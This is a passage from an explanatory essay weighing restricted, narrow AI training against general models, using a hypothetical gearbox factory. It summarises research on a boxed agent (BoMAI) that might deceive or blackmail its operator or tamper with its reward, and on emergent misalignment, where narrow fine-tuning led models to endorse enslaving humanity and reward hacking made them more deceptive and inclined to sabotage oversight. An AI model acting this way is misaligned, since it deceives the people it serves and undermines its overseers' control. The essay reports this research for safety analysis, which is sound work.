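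People who argue about restricted training often use findings about systems trained from scratch to support claims about fine-tuned models, or the reverse. The most developed work on systems trained from scratch is a mathematical proof about an agent that nobody could run, while fine-tuned models have been studied in many experiments.

### A reward that stops when the door opens

A very capable agent that maximises reward might do best by seizing control of the reward itself and stopping anyone who could take it back. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) that would have no use for such power, even if it knew exactly how to get it. They intend BoMAI to be generally intelligent, but it learns everything it knows inside one sealed room.

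The computer and a human operator share a room with one door. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, m. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer ends the episode by entering a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door unlocks. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again.

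Within an episode, the agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ

and nothing else. Unlike in the discounted sum that the factory's system might use, a reward in any later episode counts for nothing.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent thinks of a way to get rich that requires the operator to leave and open a bank account. If the operator leaves after step 60, the agent loses any reward it could have earned in the last 40 steps, and whatever the bank account achieves comes too late to earn it reward in that episode. The same holds for any plan that works through the outside world, because the agent can affect that world only through the operator.

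This protection does not depend on the agent's ignorance, unlike the protection in Drexler's specialists or STEM AI. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that an outside world exists, and they would let an operator give it data about cancer and ask for research ideas.

The agent still has a reason to influence the operator, because the operator rewards it. In the forum discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter imagined an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent earns more reward by answering no, because a yes would make the operator leave. Cohen accepted that the method suits only tasks that an operator can reward without leaving. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the same discussion that such an agent gives answers that look good rather than answers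 that are good, and that its users would fall behind people with less restricted advisers.

Cohen and colleagues reply that people can safely experiment with an agent that deceives only its operator. For example, a team could ask it for the best argument against its own earlier proposal. Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously, in which the agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward, but the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

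### What the proof assumes

The argument about the bank account describes how the room really works, but the agent acts on a learned model of it. Two models can fit all the agent's experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator types, and in the other it is the number stored in a particular memory cell of the computer. These numbers have always matched, but an agent using the second model might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the cell.

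To make the agent favour the harmless model, Cohen and colleagues give each model a starting weight that shrinks with the working memory it needs during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells gets a weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A model in which outside events can change the current reward has to keep track of those events while the episode runs. A model of the room alone can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens, so it should need less memory.

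Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards in it do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused during the same episode. Their theorem is then

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model) = 1

The proof combines two results with an assumption. With enough experience, the agent's chosen model predicts what actually happens to the agent to any desired accuracy. A severe enough memory penalty will probably eventually exclude every model that needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The proof assumes that any very accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than this, so only benign models remain. A separate theorem states that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes but does so less and less often.

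The gearbox factory would break every one of the assumptions:

| What the argument needs | The sealed room | The gearbox factory |
|---|---|---|
| The true world is among the models the agent considers | The agent considers every computable model | A neural network holds one approximate model, limited by its size and training |
| Accurate models that are not benign take more memory | Plausible, with slight evidence from simulated tasks | Outside events do change the score during a shift, so an accurate model has to include them |
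| Nobody tampers with the computer | The hardware sits inside a wall, out of the operator's reach | Technicians service the computer, and test-bench scores pass through ordinary cables and files |
| Nothing gets out until the episode ends | Two concrete boxes, two near-vacuums and a metal cage surround the operator | Lorries, messages and staff come and go all day |

The evidence about memory comes from ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. For each task, Cohen and colleagues looked up the smallest neural network that performed above the median on a public leaderboard. These networks had at most 24 units in their widest layer for tasks with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for the two tasks with 24 variables. Cohen and colleagues say this evidence is not conclusive.

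In their room, the operator types by blocking laser beams, and explosives destroy the whole apparatus if air leaks into either vacuum. The design is strange, but they think a large company could afford it.

A factory cannot be a sealed room, because its product has to leave the building. Suppose the engineers made each shift one episode. If the system tells the shift leader in the morning that the steel is too soft, she may phone the supplier, and better steel may arrive that afternoon. This would raise the system's score before the episode ends, so training would reward the system for influencing the outside world, and would reward it just as much if the message were false. Training in the simulator comes closer to the sealed room, since no real supplier can change a simulated score, but the trained weights are then used on the real line.

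Short episodes can also make a system run a factory badly. If changing a cutter loses 20 gearboxes today and saves 60 over the following week, a system that counts only today's gearboxes will put off the change. The engineers could lengthen the episode to a week, but that would also give the system a week to benefit from outside influence. They could instead add points for sharp cutters at the end of each shift, but they would also need to identify and reward everything else that matters the next day.

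Even in the sealed room, the theorem does not establish how many episodes must pass before the agent is safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it could plan anything elaborate outside, but they call this argument informal. They also call the algorithm "wildly intractable", because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), repeats both limits.

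The proof shows that a restricted environment can, in principle, remove an agent's reason to seek power outside it, whatever the agent knows. This makes it useful for the factory's engineers to check whether anything outside the environment can change the score before it is final. The proof does not show what aims an ordinary neural network would acquire from furnace logs, and it is not evidence that such a network would be dangerous.

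### Bad code, and then bad answers to everything

Fine-tuning a general model raises a different worry, that narrow training can make it misbehave on subjects the training didn't cover. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They found it in several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to Nature Asia, a website of the journal's publisher.

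Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

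Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. That is still well above zero, and it is hard to dismiss because the misalignment did not appear when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on secure code instead, so training on code was not enough to cause it.

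Training a model on bad advice seems to do more damage than training it on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on the different sets of answers. Wrong answers in any subject produced broad misalignment, and correct ones did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

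Other researchers have repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reuses the original code examples on a general-purpose Qwen model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmful medical, legal or security advice subtle enough to get past safety filters. The highest rate in the table below is for a Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, reported in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

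| Model | Narrow training data | Misaligned answers | Misaligned answers in the comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on 8 selected questions, 6% on 48 fixed in advance | 0% on the selected questions (original model) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code | 2.1% or 4.8%, depending on the prompt format | About 0% (secure code) |
| Four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters | Subtly harmful advice | 17% to 35% | 0% to 0.4% (sound advice) |
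| Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial advice | 40.7% | 0% (aligned model) |

The questions and grading differ between rows, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons across rows. The 0.4 per cent for Vetter and colleagues' comparison models is one answer out of 240.

Training on insecure code does not have this effect on every model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and had them complete 240 neutral sentence openings. One opening asked for the speaker's response to being betrayed by someone they trusted. One model wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, and about tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. But only two models became reliably more misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so in one run.

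A factory could not rely on a smaller model being safer, though. All four models that Vetter and colleagues tested went wrong, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched the training data from code to reckless medical advice, all 12 of their models became misaligned. However, their test includes questions about safety and harm, so some of the misalignment after medical training may reflect what the models were directly taught rather than a spread to new subjects.

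### Villains learned in pretraining

Training a model on bad car maintenance advice can lead it to recommend robbery. To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of simpler features, many of which a person can interpret. A few of these features corresponded to badly behaved characters. Strengthening one of them, called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

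On this account, pretraining on human text taught the model to represent many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give it, including that character's views on other subjects. After Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, it sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" in the reasoning it writes before answering.

They also think the training probably selected something the model already contained, because reinforcement learning was enough. A reward is one number, which conveys far less than a written answer.

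*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a stronger test of cause and effect. Blocking a small set of persona-related directions in a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace such features to their source. The training data for their four models is unpublished, so they searched a million web documents from an open collection instead. The documents that most strongly activated the harmful features included recurring stories about villains, domination and what the paper calls "harmful agency". Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did, so the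 form of the text or its machine-made phrasing must matter as well as the subject.

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest another explanation, that narrow training wears away good behaviour developers had added earlier. They found that models that behaved better at first deteriorated more. Wang and colleagues' results fit this less well, because a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict a model's answers after narrow fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand, which again suggests that much depends on the model's state before fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested.

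If the persona account is right, there is reason to doubt that the same thing would happen to the scheduler trained from scratch. Furnace logs contain no villainous characters, so training on them could not strengthen a villainous persona. A faulty scoring rule might teach the scheduler to hide scrap from the test bench, but the scheduler would have no broader concept of dishonesty to apply elsewhere. This is an inference from a disputed mechanism. Every experiment on emergent misalignment described here began with a general model, so none shows how a network trained only on factory data would behave.

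### Accidents and remedies in a fine-tuned model

The owners of the gearbox factory are unlikely to deliberately train a general model on bad advice, but some could get into the training data by accident. Their repair notes might include years of tips from a technician who liked to run spindles past their limits. Wang and colleagues found that how misaligned a model becomes depends on the share of wrong answers in the data. Text written by people seems less harmful than deliberately incorrect text written by a model. The human-written text caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent, or when the original model was already slightly misaligned.

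Flaws in the scoring rule may be more likely to cause trouble. Wang and colleagues saw no broad misalignment in models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but the models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A general model might change in the same way if it discovered a furnace cycle that scores well only in the simulator.

Several remedies work at least partly. Wang and colleagues completely suppressed the misalignment in a model that training on insecure code had misaligned by training it further on 200 harmless examples. Such examples need not be related to good behaviour. Steering the Llama model in the table towards honesty helped less, leaving more than 20 per cent of its answers misaligned.

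Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training earlier. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model they tested, had acquired 93 per cent of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40 in one run, and its misbehaviour on other subjects became measurable only after that. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, they could stop in time and keep at least 90 per cent of the skill. They could never do this with medical advice. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions OpenAI does not release, they instead cut the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, to 3 per cent of the default. That removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill. Zhang and colleagues, however, tried several learning schedules and found none that clearly improved behaviour for the same success at the narrow task.

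Stopping training early helps only if someone notices the problem. A gearbox factory that measures scrap rates and late deliveries would not learn how its model answers a worried employee, so its engineers would have to ask the model questions unrelated to gearboxes.

### Whether skills spread as well

Training on a narrow task might also make a general model more capable in other domains. If months of reinforcement learning on furnace schedules improved its general planning ability, the owners would be containing a more capable system than the one they tested.

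*Breaking Barriers* (2025) examines whether reinforcement learning after a model's main training improves its performance outside the training domain. Training on mathematics improved performance in code, and vice versa. Neither improved reasoning in subjects that depend heavily on knowledge, and performance did not improve generally across unfamiliar subjects. Even within one subject, the gains depended on how similar the tasks were in structure. The pattern held when the experimenters trained for longer, used another learning algorithm, or switched to a small Llama model.

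This suggests that practice at scheduling furnaces could make the factory's general model better at lorry timetables but probably not at contract law.

Bad behaviour spreads more widely than skill. This may be because a change of persona only redirects abilities the model already has, while skill in a new subject requires facts and methods that the training didn't supply.

The scheduler trained from scratch has no knowledge of mathematics or law for practice to improve, so these results provide little evidence about it. Its engineers could test it by putting it in charge of a simulated bakery, with ovens instead of furnaces, and measuring whether it learns the job faster than a network with random weights.

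## What narrow training costs in usefulness

A narrow system may be safer than a general one and still not be worth buying. Carlsmith compares specialised systems with the separate devices a smartphone replaces. The best torch, camera and loudspeaker outperform the versions in a phone because their designers could focus on one function. He adds that developers can probably shape an AI system for one task much more thoroughly than an employer can shape a person.

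Most people carry a phone rather than a separate device for each of its functions. One device costs less to make and store than several. Specialised systems can also be hard to coordinate, just as a manager might prefer one personal assistant to separate ones for e-mail, scheduling and travel. For a factory, the main drawback of specialised robots may be that each redesigned product can require new ones. Carlsmith suggests that the most efficient route to widespread automation may be to build general agents that learn almost any new task quickly, even if those agents specialise later.

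### Skills that depend on simpler skills

Narrow training can also fail for a technical reason. Some skills may be too hard to learn unless the network has already learned simpler ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, demonstrated this with an artificial task. Every example is a row of 68 bits (zeros and ones), of which the first four are switches and the other 64 are data. Each switch stands for four particular data positions, which the network has to discover. When one switch is on, the correct answer is 1 if its four positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise:

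y = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) mod 2

"Mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. When all four switches are on, the network has to do the same for all 16 positions at once. This is easier in two steps, first finding the result for each group and then adding those results mod 2. If the four groups give 1, 0, 1 and 1, the sum is 3, so the answer is 1.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples.

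A network that looks at only 15 of the 16 correct positions does no better than chance, so it gets no sign that it is close. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but almost 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Training does not try the combinations one by one, but this difference may explain why it helps to find the groups separately.

Something similar could happen in the gearbox factory if a gearbox were noisy only under certain combinations of cutter wear, furnace temperature and housing alignment. A network trained only to predict the noise might never find the pattern, but one that had also learned to estimate each of the three conditions might find it quickly.

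Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and do not know whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. The simple tasks in their experiment were also parts of the combined task, so the result supports adding the right simpler tasks, which can come from the same domain. The factory's engineers could add exercises on cutter wear and nothing about contract law, but they would have to know which simpler skills the job requires. A developer who trains on much of the internet does not need to know this, because so much material is likely to cover many of those skills.

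### Cutting down a general model

If a skill does require broad training, developers could train broadly and then try to keep only that skill. Michaud and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, pruning and distillation from a larger teacher network, with training a small network from scratch. In pruning, developers delete parts of the large network and train what remains to recover its performance.

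The first comparison used handwritten digits, and the narrow task was to recognise only the even ones. The starting network had two layers of 1,200 units and recognised 98.7 per cent of all digits correctly. Each small network had to reach 97 per cent on its task. For a given size, pruning generally needed fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. It was also the only approach that consistently reached 97 per cent with fewer than 25 units.

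The second comparison used Python programs. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and trained other models from scratch or by distillation from a larger Llama model. Pruning again did much better for a given model size and amount of data. They call this finding tentative because they did not tune the settings for each model. The comparison also leaves out the resources used to pretrain the Llama model, which is reasonable only if a firm can download a pretrained model instead of training its own.

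The more serious problem for restricted training is that pruning can leave behind skills it was meant to remove. Removing random parts of the Llama model worked about as well, after further training, as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. This suggests that the model's knowledge of Python is not confined to a separate set of units that developers could keep while deleting the rest. In some networks trained on the artificial task, a little further training restored a skill that Michaud and colleagues had meant to remove, even though they had pruned as much as they could while preserving another skill.

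They had more success when they first trained the network with an added penalty:

L(θ) + λ · Σ √(Σ θᵢ²)

L(θ) is the error on the task to be kept. The inner sum covers all the weights θᵢ attached to one unit, the outer sum covers all the units, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since every unit with non-zero weights adds to the penalty, training tends to shut down whole units that the task does not need. After 10,000 steps with λ at 0.001, pruning removed the unwanted skill, and further training could not bring it back.

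Nobody knows whether this would work for knowledge of people in a large language model. Michaud and colleagues did not measure their Python models' knowledge of other subjects. A firm that buys a pruned model may therefore get narrow competence cheaply but have little assurance that the model lacks knowledge of other subjects.

### Comparing general and specialised robots

Robots offer a more realistic test of how much narrow training reduces usefulness. Many now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a general model of this kind. Its developers reported high success rates in real homes, but *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, cautions that the developers chose the conditions themselves and that nobody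 has independently reproduced the results.

*Colosseum V2* (2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller model without π0.5's broad pretraining. ACT succeeded more often under the standard conditions, but π0.5 handled changes to the scene's appearance or the required movements better. The comparison is imperfect because the two models had different training settings and π0.5 may have needed more fine-tuning data than was available.

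*DM0* (2026) reports a large advantage for the specialist version of a robot model over the generalist. In *UniDex-ViTac* (2026), ten controllers that each learned to handle one object in simulation beat a single controller for all ten. Those specialists used information that a real robot's sensors would not provide, so part of their lead is artificial. In a fairer comparison from the same paper, one network also had this information and trained on all ten objects for 10,000 updates, the same total as the ten specialists combined. It reached only 56 per cent by the end of training.

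Broader models sometimes beat specialists on the specialists' own tests. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that one model trained on many robots and scenes outperformed most models fine-tuned for a single benchmark. *StarVLA-α* (2026) found that a model trained on five datasets together scored 3.5 per cent better on a set of 24 difficult tasks than one trained on that set alone. Both results come from the models' developers.

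The strongest result for generality is in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), by Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple. They had a general AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, command a robot arm directly, with no demonstrations or training for the tasks. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across 12 real tasks, such as nesting cups or sorting tools into a bin, compared with 30 for π0.5.

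| Test | Broader system | Narrower system |
|---|---|---|
| *Colosseum V2*, one arm | π0.5: 21.2% | ACT: 29.2% |
| *Colosseum V2*, two arms | π0.5: 12.6% | ACT: 44.5% |
| *DM0*, several kinds of robot | Generalist version: 37.3% | Specialist version: 62.0% |
| *UniDex-ViTac*, ten objects | One controller: 68.3% | Ten controllers: 94.3% on average |
| *Qwen-VLA*, one simulated arm | Qwen-VLA: 73.7% | StarVLA-OFT: 64.6% |
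| Bagherieh and colleagues, 12 real tasks | Claude Opus 5.5: 96.3% | π0.5: 27.8% |

π0.5 appears in the table as both a broader and a narrower system, because robotics researchers use "specialist" loosely. For Bagherieh and colleagues, it means a model built to control robots, even one trained on a wide range of them. Elsewhere it often means a general model fine-tuned for one test. Only ACT and the single-object controllers come close to restricted training, and both beat the broader systems in familiar conditions.

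Generality helped more when the task was unfamiliar or the instruction vague. In a simulated test by Bagherieh and colleagues, vague instructions reduced π0.5's success rate from 28.0 to 15.2 per cent, but reduced that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, only from 85.6 to 84.0 per cent. The general model in the real trials also had the advantage, unrelated to its knowledge, of being able to restart the arm after a collision, while π0.5's trial ended if a collision stopped the arm.

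The general model was slow. All the systems put a cube and a banana into a bowl in all nine trials, but π0.5 took 26 seconds on average and Claude Opus 5.5 took 182, including 138 seconds of reasoning. Bagherieh and colleagues say this delay means such systems are not yet practical, but they expect the systems to become faster. Robot speeds from different papers are harder to compare because, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers report them in incompatible forms and on different chips.

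None of these comparisons measures how much usefulness a model loses when its training leaves out knowledge of people. A robot model may benefit from training on many objects, many arms or a lot of human text, but these differ greatly in what they reveal about the outside world. A model trained to handle a thousand kinds of metal part would have usefully broad skills, but might still have learned nothing about the people watching it.

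### Specialising a general robot model

A firm can also combine broad pretraining with intensive practice at one job. Physical Intelligence did this with its later model π∗0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π∗0.6*, 2025). The company pretrained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, along with images and text from the web. For each job, it then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations and let it practise, sometimes with a person taking over to correct mistakes.

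A second network learns from the attempts to predict how much longer the job will take. Each step costs one point, so a quicker success scores higher, and a failure costs a large number of extra points. The advantage of a stretch of N steps is

A = (reward over the N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

where V is the predicted total of future rewards. Suppose the second network predicts that a box will take 100 more steps, and ten steps later predicts only 80. Before any rescaling, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because those ten steps did the work of twenty. Training labels each action according to whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and the robot model learns from good and bad attempts alike. At work, it receives the label for good actions.

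In the company's own tests, π∗0.6 succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at making espresso and folding T-shirts and shorts, and about 90 per cent of the time at the folding and labelling stages of box assembly. Practice more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours nonstop, and others assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory.

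For box assembly, each round of practice used 600 attempts without help and 360 with human corrections. Each attempt could last up to ten minutes, so two rounds would take at most 320 hours of robot time, a small fraction of the data used in pretraining. The success rate rose over both rounds, but throughput fell after the first and doubled only after the second. Amin and colleagues did not train a comparable model from scratch, so we can't tell from their results how many hours a purely narrow system would need.

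The number of robots available for practice also matters. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), robots that had learned only from demonstrations plugged in a phone to charge in 15.8 per cent of trials. Learning from the combined experience of two robots raised this to 40 per cent, and learning from that of 16 robots raised it to 97.5 per cent. A plant with one or two robot arms would find it hard to collect that much experience by itself. It could buy a model that had learned in other factories, but that model would also contain knowledge from those factories.

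### Learning on working production lines

The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) describes a pilot in which the Chinese company AgiBot used reinforcement learning on production lines with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. AgiBot claims that its robots learned new skills in tens of minutes instead of weeks, and then completed every task over extended operation. It also says that switching products requires only minor hardware adjustments and some retraining.

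By April 2026, several AgiBot G2 robots were loading and unloading tablets at test stations on one of Longcheer's lines, according to a press release from AgiBot (2026). The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that four of them completed an eight-hour shift at 310 tablets an hour, with 18 to 20 seconds per operation and a success rate above 99.9 per cent.

AgiBot broadcast a longer run live from 23 to 28 June. It claims the robots completed 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99 per cent, which would mean about six or seven failures. OKDiario's *China pone robots a trabajar durante 6 días consecutivos* reports the company's figure for operating time as more than 64 hours, but a statement from AgiBot (2026) that month puts it at about 100. Together, the robots would therefore have completed about 650 to 1,000 tasks an hour. In November, Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production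 Lines* (2026) reported plans to add dozens more G2 robots to smartphone test lines at another manufacturer, Lens Technology.

These are the company's claims, and it gives no comparison with a narrow network trained for the same station. But they do suggest that a robot can reach high reliability at a repetitive job by practising on the spot. The tablet line took four months to integrate, while AgiBot claims that learning a skill took tens of minutes in its earlier pilot. The two jobs differed, but the gap suggests that training may be a small part of the work of installing a robot. If so, a factory would save little by choosing a model only because it learns faster.

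Practising on the real line also gives up the protection of a simulator, so the factory would need speed limits, guards and supervision both during and after training.

### Where narrowness was cheap

AlphaZero and AlphaFold show that narrow systems can be the best available at difficult, valuable work. AlphaZero surpassed human players, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins. Neither program needed pretraining on internet text.

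This was possible partly because chess is easy to specify and the order of a protein's building blocks largely determines its shape. Success is also easy to score, since the rules of chess determine who has won and researchers can compare a predicted protein shape with a measured one. By contrast, a robot that has to put "all the tools except the hammer" in a bin must know what people call a tool.

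Both systems also had plenty of examples. AlphaZero produced its own by playing tens of millions of games against itself. AlphaFold's developers used more than 100,000 protein structures from a public archive, which biologists had spent decades measuring. Narrow training was practical for them partly because this data already existed, but a factory with a new gearbox has no such archive to train on.

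Self-play also made AlphaZero's training gradually harder, because its opponent started out equally weak and improved at the same rate. AlphaZero could therefore learn simple skills within the domain before it needed complex ones, which may explain why it avoided the problem that Michaud and colleagues found.

The domains are also stable, since the rules of chess and the physics of proteins don't change. The gearbox factory's scheduler has some of these advantages because it can practise easily in a simulator and count the gearboxes that pass the test bench. A robot arm that has to handle each new gearbox has fewer of these advantages.

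### What two or twelve product changes would cost

Suppose the gearbox factory buys a robot arm to lift finished gearboxes onto the test bench. Each new gearbox design has a different shape and weight, so the owners have to either train a specialist model from scratch or adapt a general robot model.

*Value as Memory* (2026) gives a rough guide to how much practice the general model needs. It reports adapting a general robot model to box assembly with 200 demonstrations, 100 further attempts as preparation and 20 attempts in each round of practice, with a limit of two minutes per attempt. Assuming three rounds, that makes 360 attempts and at most 12 hours. The number of rounds is invented, as are the other inputs below, including the assumption that a specialist needs ten times as much practice.

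| Input | Specialist | Adapted general model | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice per product change | 120 hours | 12 hours | General model: based on *Value as Memory*; specialist: invented |
| Robot and technician | €100 an hour | €100 an hour | Invented |
| Testing per product change | €3,000 | €3,000 | Invented |
| Fixed cost per year | €20,000 | €80,000 | Invented |

The fixed cost covers computers and maintenance. For the general model it also covers a licence and the barriers that limit its access. If n is the number of product changes in a year, the yearly costs in euros are

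specialist: 20,000 + 15,000n

general model: 80,000 + 4,200n

| Product changes per year | Specialist | Adapted general model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | €50,000 | €88,400 |
| 12 | €200,000 | €130,400 |

The costs are equal when

n = (80,000 − 20,000) ÷ (15,000 − 4,200) ≈ 5.6

With up to five changes a year, the specialist is cheaper, and the owners also get whatever safety its limited knowledge provides. From six changes onwards, the specialist costs more, and at 12 changes the owners pay almost €70,000 a year extra for that safety.

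The result depends heavily on how much more practice the specialist needs than the general model. If it needs only three times as much, each change costs €6,600 instead of €15,000, and the break-even point rises from 5.6 to 25 changes a year. Fine-tuning can also change a general model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, so the owners might spend another €5,000 on safety testing after each change. Under the original assumption about practice, that would raise the break-even point to about 10 changes a year.

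Both models also have to keep up with the production line. A factory that makes 400 gearboxes in an eight-hour shift finishes one every 72 seconds. If lifting a gearbox took as long as putting the cube and the banana in the bowl, π0.5 would finish each one with time to spare. Claude Opus 5.5 would need 182 seconds, so the factory would have to buy three arms instead of one.

The owners could retrain the specialist less often by training it from the start on gearboxes of many sizes and weights, including some they do not yet make. If nine of the twelve new gearbox models each year fell within that range, only three would require new training. The specialist would then cost €65,000 a year, and the general model would cost €92,600 if it also needed adapting only three times. The specialist would still have learned only about gearboxes, but the wider initial training would add to its cost and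 might make it perform worse on each gearbox, as the single controller in *UniDex-ViTac* did on each object.

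## How later access undoes the limits

A factory that buys a narrow system will keep changing how it sets up and uses that system. Staff can show the model documents, train it further, give it tools or a network link, let it remember and learn on site, connect it to a general model, or act on its recommendations. Some of these six routes restore knowledge that the developers kept out, and others let the system affect things that were previously out of its reach, but none of them changes the original training data.

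### Documents placed in front of the model

A language model can use facts from its prompt, the text it receives with a request, without any change to its weights. If an engineer pastes in the manual for a furnace built last month, the model can answer questions about that furnace until the conversation ends.

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued that a model's ability to learn from its prompt defeats attempts to control it by withholding knowledge. In their example, a model knows animals by their features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If developers remove every trace of tigers, the model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can describe a tiger in one sentence and then ask about it. Removing the concept of stripes as well would make the model worse at identifying zebras.

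Let M be a model that has the withheld knowledge, M̂ the same model without it, and x a question on the subject. The claim is that for some prompt

M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

so the two models give roughly the same answer. Better removal doesn't help, because no method can leave a model more ignorant of tigers than one that never met them. But the model has to be able to follow the explanation, and it needs the simpler ideas that the explanation uses.

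Shumailov and colleagues offered an argument but no experiment. The main experimental test is *Deep Ignorance*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and their colleagues trained language models from scratch while withholding dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from research papers on the subject. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks.

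The strong filter discarded all the other documents. The weak filter did the same in the main stage of training. In the final stage, which used more scientific text, it passed suspect documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Even when the team used the classifier in both stages, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The team tested the models' knowledge of the withheld subject with four-option questions. In one version of the test, the prompt included the options and the model picked one. In the other, the prompt contained only the question, and the team checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both.

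| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | none | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed, final stage | none | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Withheld subject, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Withheld subject, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. They did better with the options shown, perhaps because some wrong answers are easy to spot without knowing the subject. The team had already removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

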